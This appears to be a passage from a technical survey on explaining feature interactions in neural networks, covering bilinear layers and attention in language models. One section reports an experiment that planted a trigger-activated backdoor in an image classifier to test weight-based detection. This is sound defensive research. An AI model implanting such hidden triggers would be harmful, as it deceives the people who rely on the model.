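In both cases, learning x1 first raises the average by 0.25, and learning it after x2 changes nothing. It changes nothing in "or" because x2 already guarantees the output that x1 would have produced, and in "and" because the low value of x2 prevents x1 from having an effect.

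If each feature is 1 when high and 0 when low, "and" is x1·x2, and "or" is x1 + x2 − x1·x2. A pair term is the product's coefficient times both features' deviations from their means. The values coincide because this is 1·½·(−½) = −¼ for "and" and −1·½·½ = −¼ for "or". Dividing by the deviations, as in the section on pair terms, recovers the coefficients 1 and −1, which distinguish the two cases.

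Oh separates them by adding labels, which also apply when a feature interacts with several others at once. Three changes in output determine the label. The standalone effect is the change when only this feature moves from its reference value to its actual value. The in-context effect is the change when it moves last, after all the others. The effect of the rest is the change when the others move without it. The labels, slightly simplified, are:

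- Inactive: the standalone and in-context effects are both negligible.
- Standalone: they are about equal.
- Reversed: they have opposite signs.
- Amplified: the in-context effect is larger.
- Redundant: the in-context effect is smaller, and the other features alone reproduce at least half of the loss.
- Gated: the in-context effect is smaller, and the others do not make up for it.

In the example, the effect of the rest is 0.25 for "or", so x1 is redundant there, and −0.25 for "and", where x1 is gated.

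These labels were correct in 86% to 88% of cases on fitted models with known mechanisms. Accuracy was at least 97% for amplified, reversed and standalone features, but only 76% for gated and 74% for redundant ones. Labels from k-SII values alone were correct in about half of cases. They were never correct for gated or redundant features, because this version of the test had no rule for telling those two apart. When Oh applied the full set of rules to k-SII values, including the effect of the rest, accuracy rose to between 88% and 91%. The improvement therefore comes from the additional comparison and does not require Oh's way of estimating the effects.

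The labels also depend on the threshold for what counts as negligible. Labels for the fitted models matched those for the true functions in 95% of cases when the threshold was a tenth of the output's standard deviation. Agreement fell to between 60% and 70% at a hundredth of the standard deviation, as small irregularities in the models began to count as interactions.

A label describes an input relative to a reference and does not identify the operation. Applying the rules to x1·x2 at (3,2) with different reference points gives x1 all six labels:

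| Reference point | Standalone effect | In-context effect | Effect of the rest | Label of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 2 | 4 | 1 | amplified |
| (1,2) | 4 | 4 | 0 | standalone |
| (1,4) | 8 | 4 | −2 | gated |
| (−4,4) | 28 | 14 | 8 | redundant |
| (1,−4) | −8 | 4 | 6 | reversed |
| (3,1) | 0 | 0 | 3 | inactive |

Each label correctly describes the comparison behind it. A reader who sees "gated" should not conclude that the model contains a switch.

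### Faithful to the model, wrong about the data

In Oh's tests on products, the fitted models were so close to the true functions that an explanation of the model was nearly an explanation of the function. This no longer holds when features carry the same information. In another test, x2 was almost a copy of x1, and the XGBoost model relied mainly on one of them. The label for x2 was "inactive" in 72% of cases. That label is correct for the model, even if both features matter in the function that produced the data.

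Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026), in *Representable but Unlearned*, distinguish three easily confused claims: that an explanation describes the trained model correctly, that the training data support what the model has learned, and that the model's predictions agree with measured effects. Their main example concerns siRNAs, short two-stranded RNA molecules that silence genes. Chemists can modify either strand, and the mixed difference of four measurements shows whether modifying both has more or less effect than the sum of the effects of modifying each alone. The measurements take the place of the true function, which nobody knows.

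A model's encoding, the step that turns a molecule into numbers, can prevent it from representing these interactions. If the encoding gives two modifications of one strand the same numbers, the model must predict the same interaction with the other strand for both. If the measured interactions are 1 and 2, the best common prediction is 1.5, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Training cannot reduce this error, which Khodagholi and Yousefi call the encoding floor.

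The data combine 15 versions of one strand with 11 of the other, which allows 14·10 = 140 independent interactions. The encoding discarded chemical features that never occurred in the training data. This left 9 distinguishable versions of one strand and 10 of the other, which allows only 8·9 = 72 independent interactions. The resulting floor was 0.0100, about 15% of the mean squared size of the measured interactions (0.0682).

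The trained network's error was 0.0683, far above the floor and slightly more than if it had predicted no interactions. The standard deviation of its predicted interactions was 0.0016, compared with 0.2224 for the measured ones. An explanation that shows almost no interaction between the strands would therefore be faithful to this network but wrong about the molecules.

Restoring the discarded features removed the floor, but retraining then reduced the error by only 0.000017. Although the network could now represent the interactions, its training data still contained no examples of the restored features. In a separate experiment, adding 200 training examples with the features most responsible for the floor didn't consistently reduce the error either.

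Accurate outputs do not guarantee accurate interactions. Khodagholi and Yousefi also evaluated a published model of RNA splicing whose encoding discards no information. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.80 for outputs but only 0.46 for interactions. Measurement noise may explain some of this gap, since each interaction combines four measurements. But a developer who checked only the output correlation could easily trust an explanation of the interactions too much.

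### Formal languages

Earlier work used grammar as the known function. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small networks to tell valid strings of symbols from slightly corrupted ones until the networks made no mistakes on the training or test data. They reasoned that such a network must rely on the rules of the language, even if nobody knows how it implements them.

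A string is valid in the first language if its first two symbols are identical, and in the second if its round and square brackets match. The score measures how highly a method ranks the interaction between two symbols that a rule connects. It is 1 if that interaction always ranks first and about 0.5 for random rankings. The table shows three of the methods with different replacements for absent symbols.

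| Method | Identical symbols: zeros | Valid strings | Corrupted strings | Brackets: zeros | Other bracket type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The choice of replacement mattered as much as the method. Zeros probably gave poor results because they do not correspond to any symbol, and a network's perfect accuracy on strings does not determine how it responds to other inputs.

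Swapping round and square brackets always produces another string, and it suits this language because matching brackets get a larger mixed difference than brackets from different pairs. Let valid strings score 1 and invalid ones 0. Swapping one bracket of a matching pair makes a valid string invalid, and swapping both makes it valid again, so the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For two brackets from different pairs, the string stays invalid after both swaps, so the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. These brackets also interact because a string is valid only if every pair matches, which is equivalent to multiplying the conditions. Since the grammar connects only matching brackets, the test is whether an explanation identifies the strongest interactions, not all the interactions that exist.

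Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail to recover the correct interactions. The results on brackets fit that conclusion, but in the first language each method had a perfect score with one of the replacements.

They then applied the same procedure to RoBERTa, a language model trained further to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. The correct interactions were unknown, so they used grammatical dependencies between words as a substitute. The best score was 0.76. Replacing words with zeros, one of the worst choices for brackets, gave some of the highest scores, up to 0.75. Replacements drawn from ordinary text usually did worse. Either the results on small languages did not predict those on RoBERTa, or RoBERTa relied less on grammatical dependencies than expected, and the experiment could not show which. The Attribution Generalisation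 problem is Jumelet and Zuidema's name for the open question of whether such results carry over.

### Models whose function is unknown

Tests on known functions are better at ruling out a method than at showing that it is reliable. Given Oh's results, a high H-statistic for a neural network is weak evidence of an important interaction. k-SII succeeded on simple formulas with eight features and one particular way of replacing absent features, so its success is harder to generalize. RoBERTa differs from the bracket networks in all three respects.

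When the function behind the data is unknown, claims about how the model's output changes can still be checked by evaluating the model. In Gosiewska and Biecek's Titanic example, the effect of second class on a young boy's predicted chance of survival depended on whether age entered the explanation first. Likewise, being two years old raised the chance by 27 percentage points if age entered before class and by 81 if it entered after. Both effects change by about 55 points with the order, which is the mixed difference of age and class in the random forest. This shows that age and class interact in the forest, whatever determined survival on the ship.

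Oh also explained a random forest that predicts medical costs, and found that obesity amplifies the effect of smoking. As an independent check, Oh reversed each person's smoking status and compared the change in predicted cost with the in-context effect of smoking. The correlation was 0.96, but a high correlation was almost certain, so the check provides little evidence that the explanation is right. The in-context effect is calculated by replacing a person's smoking status with that of random people from the data, which either leaves it unchanged or reverses it. The effect is therefore the same change in cost multiplied by the share of people with the opposite status. A stronger test of the interaction would reverse the smoking status of the same person at two body weights and compare the two changes.

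## Reading products directly from a network's weights

The tests so far evaluated a model at chosen inputs, and their results depended on those inputs and on the reference point. If a layer multiplies its features explicitly, one can instead calculate its interactions from the weights, and the result holds for every input.

### The interaction matrix

A bilinear layer computes (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), the element-by-element product of two linear maps of its input. If w and v are the first rows of the two maps, the first element is (w·x)(v·x). Multiplying this out gives a sum of terms wi·vj·xi·xj, one for each pair of features. A final linear map usually adds up the elements with different weights, which again gives a sum over pairs. Every output therefore has the form

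xᵀQx = Σ Qij·xi·xj.

The table of coefficients Q is the interaction matrix. Because xi·xj equals xj·xi, only the sum Qij + Qji affects the output, and the convention is to make the two coefficients equal.

For x1·x2, the rows are w = (1,0) and v = (0,1), and Q has 0 on the diagonal and ½ off it. Each diagonal entry of Q is the coefficient of a feature's square, which involves no interaction. For two different features, the mixed difference is 2Qij·(a − a')(b − b'), whatever the values of the other features, so the two interact exactly when Qij is not zero. Several explanations were the same at (3,2) for the product and for the additive function x1²/3 + 3x2²/4, but the additive function's Q has ⅓ and ¾ on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

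If the layer has biases, appending a constant feature equal to 1 to the input gives Q an extra row and column for the linear and constant terms. For example, (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) expands to x1·x2 − x1 − x2 + 1. The entry for x1 and x2 is still ½, whereas the pair terms in the earlier explanations changed with the reference point.

### What one input leaves out

The gradient of xᵀQx is 2Qx. For the product x1x2 at (3,2), Qx is (1, 1.5), so the gradient is (2,3), or (x2, x1) in general. Multiplying each entry of Qx by its feature gives 3 and 3, which are both the integrated gradients and the Shapley values with (0,0) as the reference point. The same relationships hold for every quadratic form, so gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all depend on the weights only through Qx.

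Many matrices Q give the same vector Qx at a single input x. The additive function's matrix, like the product's, turns (3,2) into (1, 1.5), which is why all four explanations coincided. With 512 features, Qx contains 512 numbers, while a symmetric Q has 131,328 independent entries. A reader who knows that the model is a quadratic form can recover Q from the gradients at as many linearly independent inputs as there are features. For the product, the gradients at (1,0) and (0,1) are (0,1) and (1,0), the two columns of 2Q.

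If the input changes by h, the output changes by exactly 2hᵀQx + hᵀQh. The gradient gives only the first term. Q therefore supports the output claim and the change claim without error, but it supports less of the construction claim because different layers can have the same Q. For example, a layer with one unit that multiplies x1 by x2 has the same Q as a layer with two units that computes (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4. Telling them apart requires looking at W and V themselves.

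### Eigenvectors

A matrix with 131,328 different entries is too large to read, so researchers break it into eigenvectors. These are directions v1, v2, … of length 1, at right angles to one another, each with an eigenvalue λ, such that

xᵀQx = λ1·(v1·x)² + λ2·(v2·x)² + …

For the product, the eigenvalue ½ belongs to the direction (1,1)/√2 and −½ to (1,−1)/√2, which gives

x1·x2 = ((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²)/4.

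At (3,2) this is (25 − 1)/4 = 6. The right-hand side is additive in the sum and the difference of the features, so the product has an exact additive explanation in those terms, but not in terms of x1 and x2. The explanation helps only if the sum and the difference mean something to the reader.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues applied this decomposition to trained image classifiers in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024). Each classifier had a single bilinear layer, and each class had its own Q. For handwritten digits, the strongest positive eigenvector of a class usually looked like a stroke of that digit or a typical example of it. For pictures of clothing, the eigenvectors picked out edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large enough to matter.

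Eigenvectors that look sensible are weak evidence, but Pearce and colleagues also ran several checks. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9.

Another check used a known function from an interpretability challenge. The correct label was "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. A bilinear network trained on this task had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector matched that picture. The smaller eigenvectors seemed to overfit the training data, and they disappeared with stronger regularisation. The task suits the method unusually well, because one squared projection responds equally to a pattern and its negative. The original challenge network was not bilinear, and the method does not work on it.

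The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Pearce and colleagues used the eigenvectors to construct patterns meant to make the classifier output a chosen digit, without running the network or training anything. Adding these patterns to images lowered accuracy more than adding the same pixels in random order, and made the network output the chosen digit more often. The eigenvectors also showed that a network trained without added noise relied on pixels at the edge of the image that are almost never active, and patterns confined to those pixels caused it to misclassify images.

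### A product in a small language model

In a language model, it is less clear which inputs and outputs to examine. Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn many directions, called features, only a few of which are active on any given token. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one output feature is active on words such as "not" and makes "good" or "safe" more likely to follow. The weights show that it depends on the interaction between two kinds of input feature, one for negation and one for negative sentiment, neither of which has much effect alone.

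The matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, the same pattern as ½ and −½ for the product. The two squares nearly cancel when only one factor is present, and the positive one dominates when both are present. Together, the two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and 0.76 for large activations. The overall correlation accounts for less than half of the variance, so this is a partial description. Pearce and colleagues also say they picked the example by hand.

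They also measured how well two eigenvectors approximate output features in general. In three language models, most features had a correlation above 0.75 with their approximation on inputs where the feature was active. But how well this works depends on which output directions the autoencoder finds, as well as on the model. Training one autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the model's weights stayed the same and the autoencoder's reconstruction error barely changed.

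### Removing one product and keeping another

If a network stores two products separately, it should be possible to delete one without damaging the other. In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this on known functions. They call a network structurally disentangled if its interaction matrix splits into orthogonal components that match the parts of the task.

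Their theory follows the interaction matrix during idealised training with infinitely small steps. If the target matrix has components of strength si and the network has learned strengths ci, each ci moves towards its own si at a rate that does not depend on the other components. Setting one target to zero then erases only that component. The derivation assumes that the learned matrix already lines up with the target's components, so it explains why the components stay separate during training but not how the network learns them in the first place.

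In one experiment, the target was x1ᵀAx2 + x2ᵀBx3, where x1, x2 and x3 are groups of features and both terms use x2. Most active units in the bilinear network contributed to only one term, whereas most units in a ReLU network responded to all three groups. Nema and colleagues then removed units in order of their contribution to the first term. In the bilinear network, they could eliminate nearly all of the first term and keep over 90% of the accuracy on the second. In the ReLU network, removing the first term also reduced accuracy on the second.

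The units separated the terms here, but eigenvectors might not have. In the simplest case, x1·x2 + x2·x3 with single features, Q correctly shows two interactions and a zero for the pair x1 and x3. Archipelago could not show this because it merged the three features into one group. But the two eigenvectors of Q with nonzero eigenvalues point along (1, √2, 1) and (1, −√2, 1). Each involves all three features, so deleting either one damages both products. Eigenvectors must be at right angles to one another, even when the concepts people care about are not. Pearce and colleagues also warn that an eigenvector need not represent a single concept.

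Nema and colleagues also applied the same networks repeatedly. In one task, the networks learned to step from each number to the next on a cycle of 400. The bilinear network's predictions stayed accurate for about 80 steps, while the ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks failed within 10. But the test multiplied the predicted probabilities from step to step. If each top answer were instead fed back as the next input, a network whose top answer is always right would never fail, so part of the gap may reflect differences in confidence rather than in how well the networks learned the rule.

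In another task, the networks learned to rotate an object by small steps, and those with multiplication kept a quantity that should equal 1 nearly constant for 200 steps. The true update multiplies the object's orientation by its angular velocity, and the bilinear layer has this operation built in. A ReLU network has to approximate the multiplication with linear pieces, and far outside its training data its output continues along the last piece. Nema and colleagues do not expect the advantage to carry over automatically to tasks without such algebraic structure.

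### When two networks compute the same function

An explanation that replaces part of a network can match its outputs on the available data and still compute something else, as Olah's transcoders did. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to compare bilinear networks using only their weights. The measure, tensor similarity, is the average product of the two networks' outputs divided by the product of their root-mean-square sizes. The average is over normally distributed inputs, and for quadratic forms a short formula gives it from the two matrices. For a single layer, the similarity is 1 exactly when one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's.

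The product and the additive function x1²/3 + 3x2²/4 have a similarity of 0. The measure can also show how much a simplified explanation leaves out. For example, keeping only the positive eigenvector of the product gives (x1 + x2)²/4, which has a similarity of 0.58 with the full product.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a trigger activates. They trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, then trained it further with a small black diamond added to 10% of the images and all of those images labelled 9. The network learned to classify 96% of images with the diamond as a 9, and its accuracy on ordinary test images was 81%. The table shows how clearly each measure separates the versions of the network saved before the backdoor from those saved after it.

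| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |
| Direct comparison of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond works best, but it requires knowing the trigger in advance. Tensor similarity needs no images and can identify the affected digit. However, it requires an earlier version of the network for comparison, and it can't show whether a change in the function is a backdoor.

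### Stacked layers

One bilinear layer computes a polynomial of degree 2. A second layer multiplies pairs of these results, which gives degree 4. The degree doubles with each layer, so twelve layers give degree 4,096. With 512 features, there are 131,328 possible products of two features but about 2.9 billion products of four. One can still read each layer separately, but listing every interaction between the network's inputs and its final output soon becomes impossible.

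Tensor similarity avoids writing out the full polynomial by comparing two networks one layer at a time. This makes it practical for deeper models, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used it to follow the training of a two-layer language model. But it weakens the guarantee. A score of 1 still proves that two deep networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, but a low score may only mean that they compute the same function in different ways. For example, one network might square x1 and x2 in its first layer and multiply the results in its second, while another multiplies x1 by x2 first and then squares the result. Both compute x1²·x2², but their layer-by-layer similarity is 0.

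### Gates with a further nonlinearity

Most current language models use gated units such as SwiGLU, which computes Swish(Wx) ⊙ (Vx). Swish is not a polynomial, so no matrix Q can reproduce the unit exactly, and the interaction between features again depends on the input. In the simplest case, Swish(x1)·x2, raising both features by 1 from (3,2) gives a mixed difference of 1.07, close to the 1 that x1·x2 would give. Starting from (−4,2), the mixed difference is −0.07, because the gate is almost closed.

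An approximate Q might still be useful, but one attempt had little success. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) studied 36 feed-forward blocks, the parts of a language model that process each token separately, in three small models. For each block, Whipp found the best linear approximation and then added a bilinear term built from 16 products. The linear part explained between about 22% and over 99% of the variance. The bilinear term typically added less than one percentage point and never more than 13, even in the model with SwiGLU units. Whipp concludes that the remainder is of higher order or spread over many products. The second possibility is plausible because each SwiGLU block contains 3,072 gated units, and 16 products could easily be too few to summarise them.

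Another option is to remove the nonlinearity. Swish has an adjustable form, x·sigmoid(βx), which becomes linear when β reaches 0. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to 0 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on 400 million more tokens. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained equally long without the change. Q then describes the converted layers exactly, but the original model may have computed its answers differently.

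Quadratic forms can also describe the activations of an unmodified model. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) trains an autoencoder to reconstruct all pairwise products of a model's activations instead of the activations themselves. Each feature it learns is a quadratic form, so one can read the feature's shape from the autoencoder's weights. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) reports features in the language model Qwen 3.5 that combine several directions, such as one that groups the different tokens of "U.S." into small clusters.

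The descriptions of these features can be misleading. Dooms and colleagues present (w1·x)² + (w2·x)² as a detector for w1 and w2 together, but a large value of either projection is enough to activate it. A detector that needs both would multiply the projections. The individual features were also unstable. Autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training encouraged sparse activity agreed on over 90% of the overall structure when those settings were similar, but on only 15% to 50% of the individual features. Dooms and colleagues did not test whether removing a feature changes what the model does, and leave this to future work.

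### The cost of bilinear layers

Exact reading requires a model built with bilinear layers, so the performance of those layers matters. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared several kinds of layer in models with equal numbers of parameters and operations. After the longer training run, the log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.677 for ReLU, 1.648 for bilinear layers and 1.633 for GEGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU. After the shorter run, it was 1.960 for bilinear layers and 1.944 for SwiGLU.

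Pearce and colleagues found a similar gap in a model with about 30 million parameters. SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the same loss, but the bilinear layers ran faster, and with equal training time the losses were 1.336 and 1.337. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) reports practically no difference between SwiGLU and bilinear layers at about 500 million parameters.

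Making the whole model polynomial reduces efficiency more, because it also requires replacing the softmax in attention. Riggs replaced it with the product of two attention patterns, and the resulting model, with about 10% more parameters, needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Allowing for differences in speed and tuning, Riggs estimates that this kind of attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than standard attention. Smaller models did much worse with the change, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for softmax. All these models are far smaller than the leading language models, so the effect on efficiency at that scale is unknown.

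## Interventions in language models whose attention multiplies features

Most language models compute attention scores as exact products of features, although the models as a whole are not polynomials. In every layer, attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token it could read. The dot product of the query and a key is the attention score for that key's token. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head reads from each token in proportion to its weight.

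The score has the bilinear form xqᵀ·W·xk, where xq and xk are the vectors that represent the two tokens in that layer and W depends only on the head's weights. A feature of one token therefore multiplies a feature of the other. The head then multiplies a second time, scaling the information at each position by that position's attention weight.

### Graphs with frozen attention

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, applied the method to a small 18-layer model and to the company's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A transcoder, which has sparse internal features, replaces the parts of the model that process each token separately. The features active on the prompt become the nodes of the graph.

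The method makes the edges linear by freezing the attention weights and normalisation factors, much as Golden did. Each edge is then the source feature's activation times a fixed weight, and the edges into a feature add up to its input. Error terms add back whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, so the graph matches every activation and output on its prompt exactly.

Because this match is guaranteed, Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same changes in the original model and its linear replacement, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

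Graphs built with frozen attention also don't show why heads attend to particular words. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly shows that information flowed from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the heads attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless", and they chose their main case studies to avoid the problem.

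### Multiplying out the score

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, proposed a remedy, which they call QK attribution after the query and the key. It works as follows:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder to write each token's vector as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error.
2. For each edge of the graph that connects two tokens, calculate how much each attention head contributes to it.
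3. For the heads that contribute most, insert the two sums into xqᵀ·W·xk and multiply out.
4. List the resulting pairs of features by size.

The second step required a different kind of graph, because the number of possible chains of attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues computed features at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one head at a time. However, edges through the layers that process tokens separately are then no longer linear, and may be accurate only for inputs close to the current one.

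An invented example with two features on each side shows the third step. The query comes from the second "Aunt" and the key from "Sally". The activations are in brackets, and each cell is the product of two activations and a weight from W.

| Query feature | Key: "name of an aunt" (2) | Key: "first name" (4) |
|---|---|---|
| "follows a mention of an aunt" (3) | 3·2·1 = 6 | 3·4·¼ = 3 |
| "a name comes next" (1) | 1·2·(−1) = −2 | 1·4·½ = 2 |

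The four terms add up to a score of 9. Removing "name of an aunt" from the key deletes the first column and leaves 5. Removing "follows a mention of an aunt" from the query deletes the first row and leaves 0. Removing both leaves 2. The mixed difference is 9 − 5 − 0 + 2 = 6, which is the entry for that pair. Each entry is therefore a pair term with zero activation as the reference point, so there is no need to divide the 6 between the two features.

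The sum is exact for any way of splitting the two vectors, even into features the model doesn't use, so its exactness doesn't show whether the listed features matter. Kamath and colleagues investigated that by changing the features.

### Changing what the heads match

For "Aunt Sally", the lists suggested that the heads look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues chose the heads that contributed most to the edge, between 3% and 10% of all heads. They then removed the feature "name of aunt or uncle" from "Sally", but only where these heads compute their scores, so the information that the heads copy stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. This is good evidence that the feature helps determine where the heads read.

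In a variant of the prompt, which contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later a second "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". The feature "Mary" in the query matches "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" in the query matches the same feature in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak. Listing the pairs lets a reader distinguish this head from one that responds to all four combinations, which would be impossible with one number per feature.

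The French prompt asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), and the model answers "grand" (large). The earlier graph showed features for "small" activating features for "large", but not what caused the reversal. Using QK attribution, Kamath and colleagues found a limited group of heads that respond to the idea of an opposite in the query and to adjectives in the key. When they suppressed the "opposite" features in the query, "grand" became much less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing the "adjective" features in the key had a similar but smaller effect.

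In the multiple-choice example, the model must say when the Second World War ended, choosing from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The important heads attend to a token when the query indicates that a multiple-choice answer is due and the token's key contains a "correct answer" feature. They also favour correct answers to some extent whatever the query. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B, then also added it to those of A or C. This steering changed the model's answer, which they take as confirmation of the mechanism. How the model recognises 1945 as correct remains unknown, because error terms hide the earlier steps.

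The example closest to a plain product is a yes-or-no question. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of attention heads scores "banana" with "yellow" positively and "banana" with "red" negatively, while another set does the reverse. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. When they weakened one "yellow" feature and strengthened one "red" feature in the query, the answer changed from yes to no. The weights also fit the two-set account, since the eigenvalues of W are mostly positive for the first set and mostly negative for the second. The same heads help to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

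### Competition between positions

A list of pairs explains one score, but the attention weight depends on all the scores. If "Sally" has the score 9 from the example and the only other position has 8, softmax gives "Sally" 73% of the attention. If the other score rises to 12, that share falls to 5%, even though the numbers in the table for "Sally" have not changed. A pair of features that adds 6 to both scores would top both lists but have no effect on the attention weights.

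Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method also gives the terms for the other positions, including negative terms that keep a head from attending to those positions. But researchers have to find the important negative terms by hand.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) addresses the competition directly. Its method, ACC++, splits the outputs of earlier components into the directions that a head uses to compute its scores. It ranks these pieces by their effect on the final attention weight, using integrated gradients, and removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. An earlier version used a linear substitute for softmax and defined the pieces less precisely. On sentences in which the model must identify who receives something, the earlier version needed an average of 7,086 edges to explain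 Gemma-2 2B, compared with 215 for ACC++.

Short descriptions written by a language model fitted 31% to 63% of the pieces better than chance, depending on the model. The stopping rule guarantees that removing the selected pieces changes where the head attends, but not that it changes the model's answer. Franco and colleagues tested the effect on the answer separately and found that removing some of the pieces often measurably affected performance.

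Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, trace credit back through attention without changing anything in the model. Because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, they measure how much a component's contribution varies between positions. One version of their method fixes the query and gives the key all the credit for the score. Another gives a third each to the query, the key and the information that the head copies. Both are conventions, like the splits (6,0) and (3,3) of the product at (3,2).

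### Many heads acting together

Studying one head at a time may also mislead. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues needed fewer than half as many heads once they froze the attention of all the others. They suspect that later heads otherwise take over when earlier ones stop attending. An experiment that changes a single head could therefore find no effect even if the model normally relies on that head.

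In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues give preliminary evidence that the model spreads some functions over several heads. They trained transcoders for attention layers in which each feature could use any mixture of heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. But in *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) still had no confirmed example from a real language model of a behaviour that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together.

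Luger and colleagues examined heads on ordinary text as well as on selected prompts. The head from the multiple-choice example turned out to have a broader role, since none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, but they do not yet have a description precise enough to test. The label "finds the correct answer" fits the original prompt but would mislead anyone who applied it to other text.

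They also found a head that responds when a place does not belong with others. They used 185 sentences that said five cities were all in one country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The head's queries for countries and keys for cities explain this. After subtracting the averages, the cosine similarity between a country's query and a city's key was −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for foreign cities.

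Both sides of the pair vary in these figures, so we can use them to test directly for an interaction. For two countries and one city from each, the mixed difference of the average similarities is −0.47 − 0.01 − 0.01 − 0.47 = −0.96, which is far from zero.

### Finding feature pairs by contrast

QK attribution depends on the features that an autoencoder learns. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) don't use an autoencoder, but they have to choose which feature to look for in advance. For a query about fruit, for example, they collect the keys of fruits and of other items. They multiply every entry of the query by every entry of a key and average the resulting tables separately for the matching and non-matching keys. Subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever does not depend on the match. A singular value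 decomposition of the difference then gives the directions in the query and the key that carry the feature.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads they trained on a known task. Each item in a list had two hidden variables, and the head had to find the item whose variables matched those of the query. When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each. Swapping these components between the keys of two items moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping random directions had much less effect. In heads with too few dimensions, the two variables shared directions and the method gave the wrong number of dimensions.

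The interventions moved attention less completely in Llama 3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Some of its heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Exchanging the five directions that correspond to five categories moved attention from fruits to animals, for example, but not all of it. In another task, the prompt says which of nine boxes contains which object. The heads find the right box partly by the object's place in the list and partly by its name. Exchanging the components that correspond to either the place or the name moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it.

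The method can also divide each score into a part for the place, a part for the name and an unexplained remainder. If the directions for place and name overlap, the shared part is credited to whichever the calculation removes first, much as the credit in Break Down depends on the order of the features.

### Testing without a known function

Attribution graphs and QK attributions add up to the correct total even if the features are badly chosen, but an intervention can fail to have the predicted effect. If the "name of aunt or uncle" feature had been irrelevant, removing it would have left the answer as "Sally". Interventions therefore test the change claim for internal features. They also test the construction claim, to the extent that they show the effect passes through a particular route in the model.

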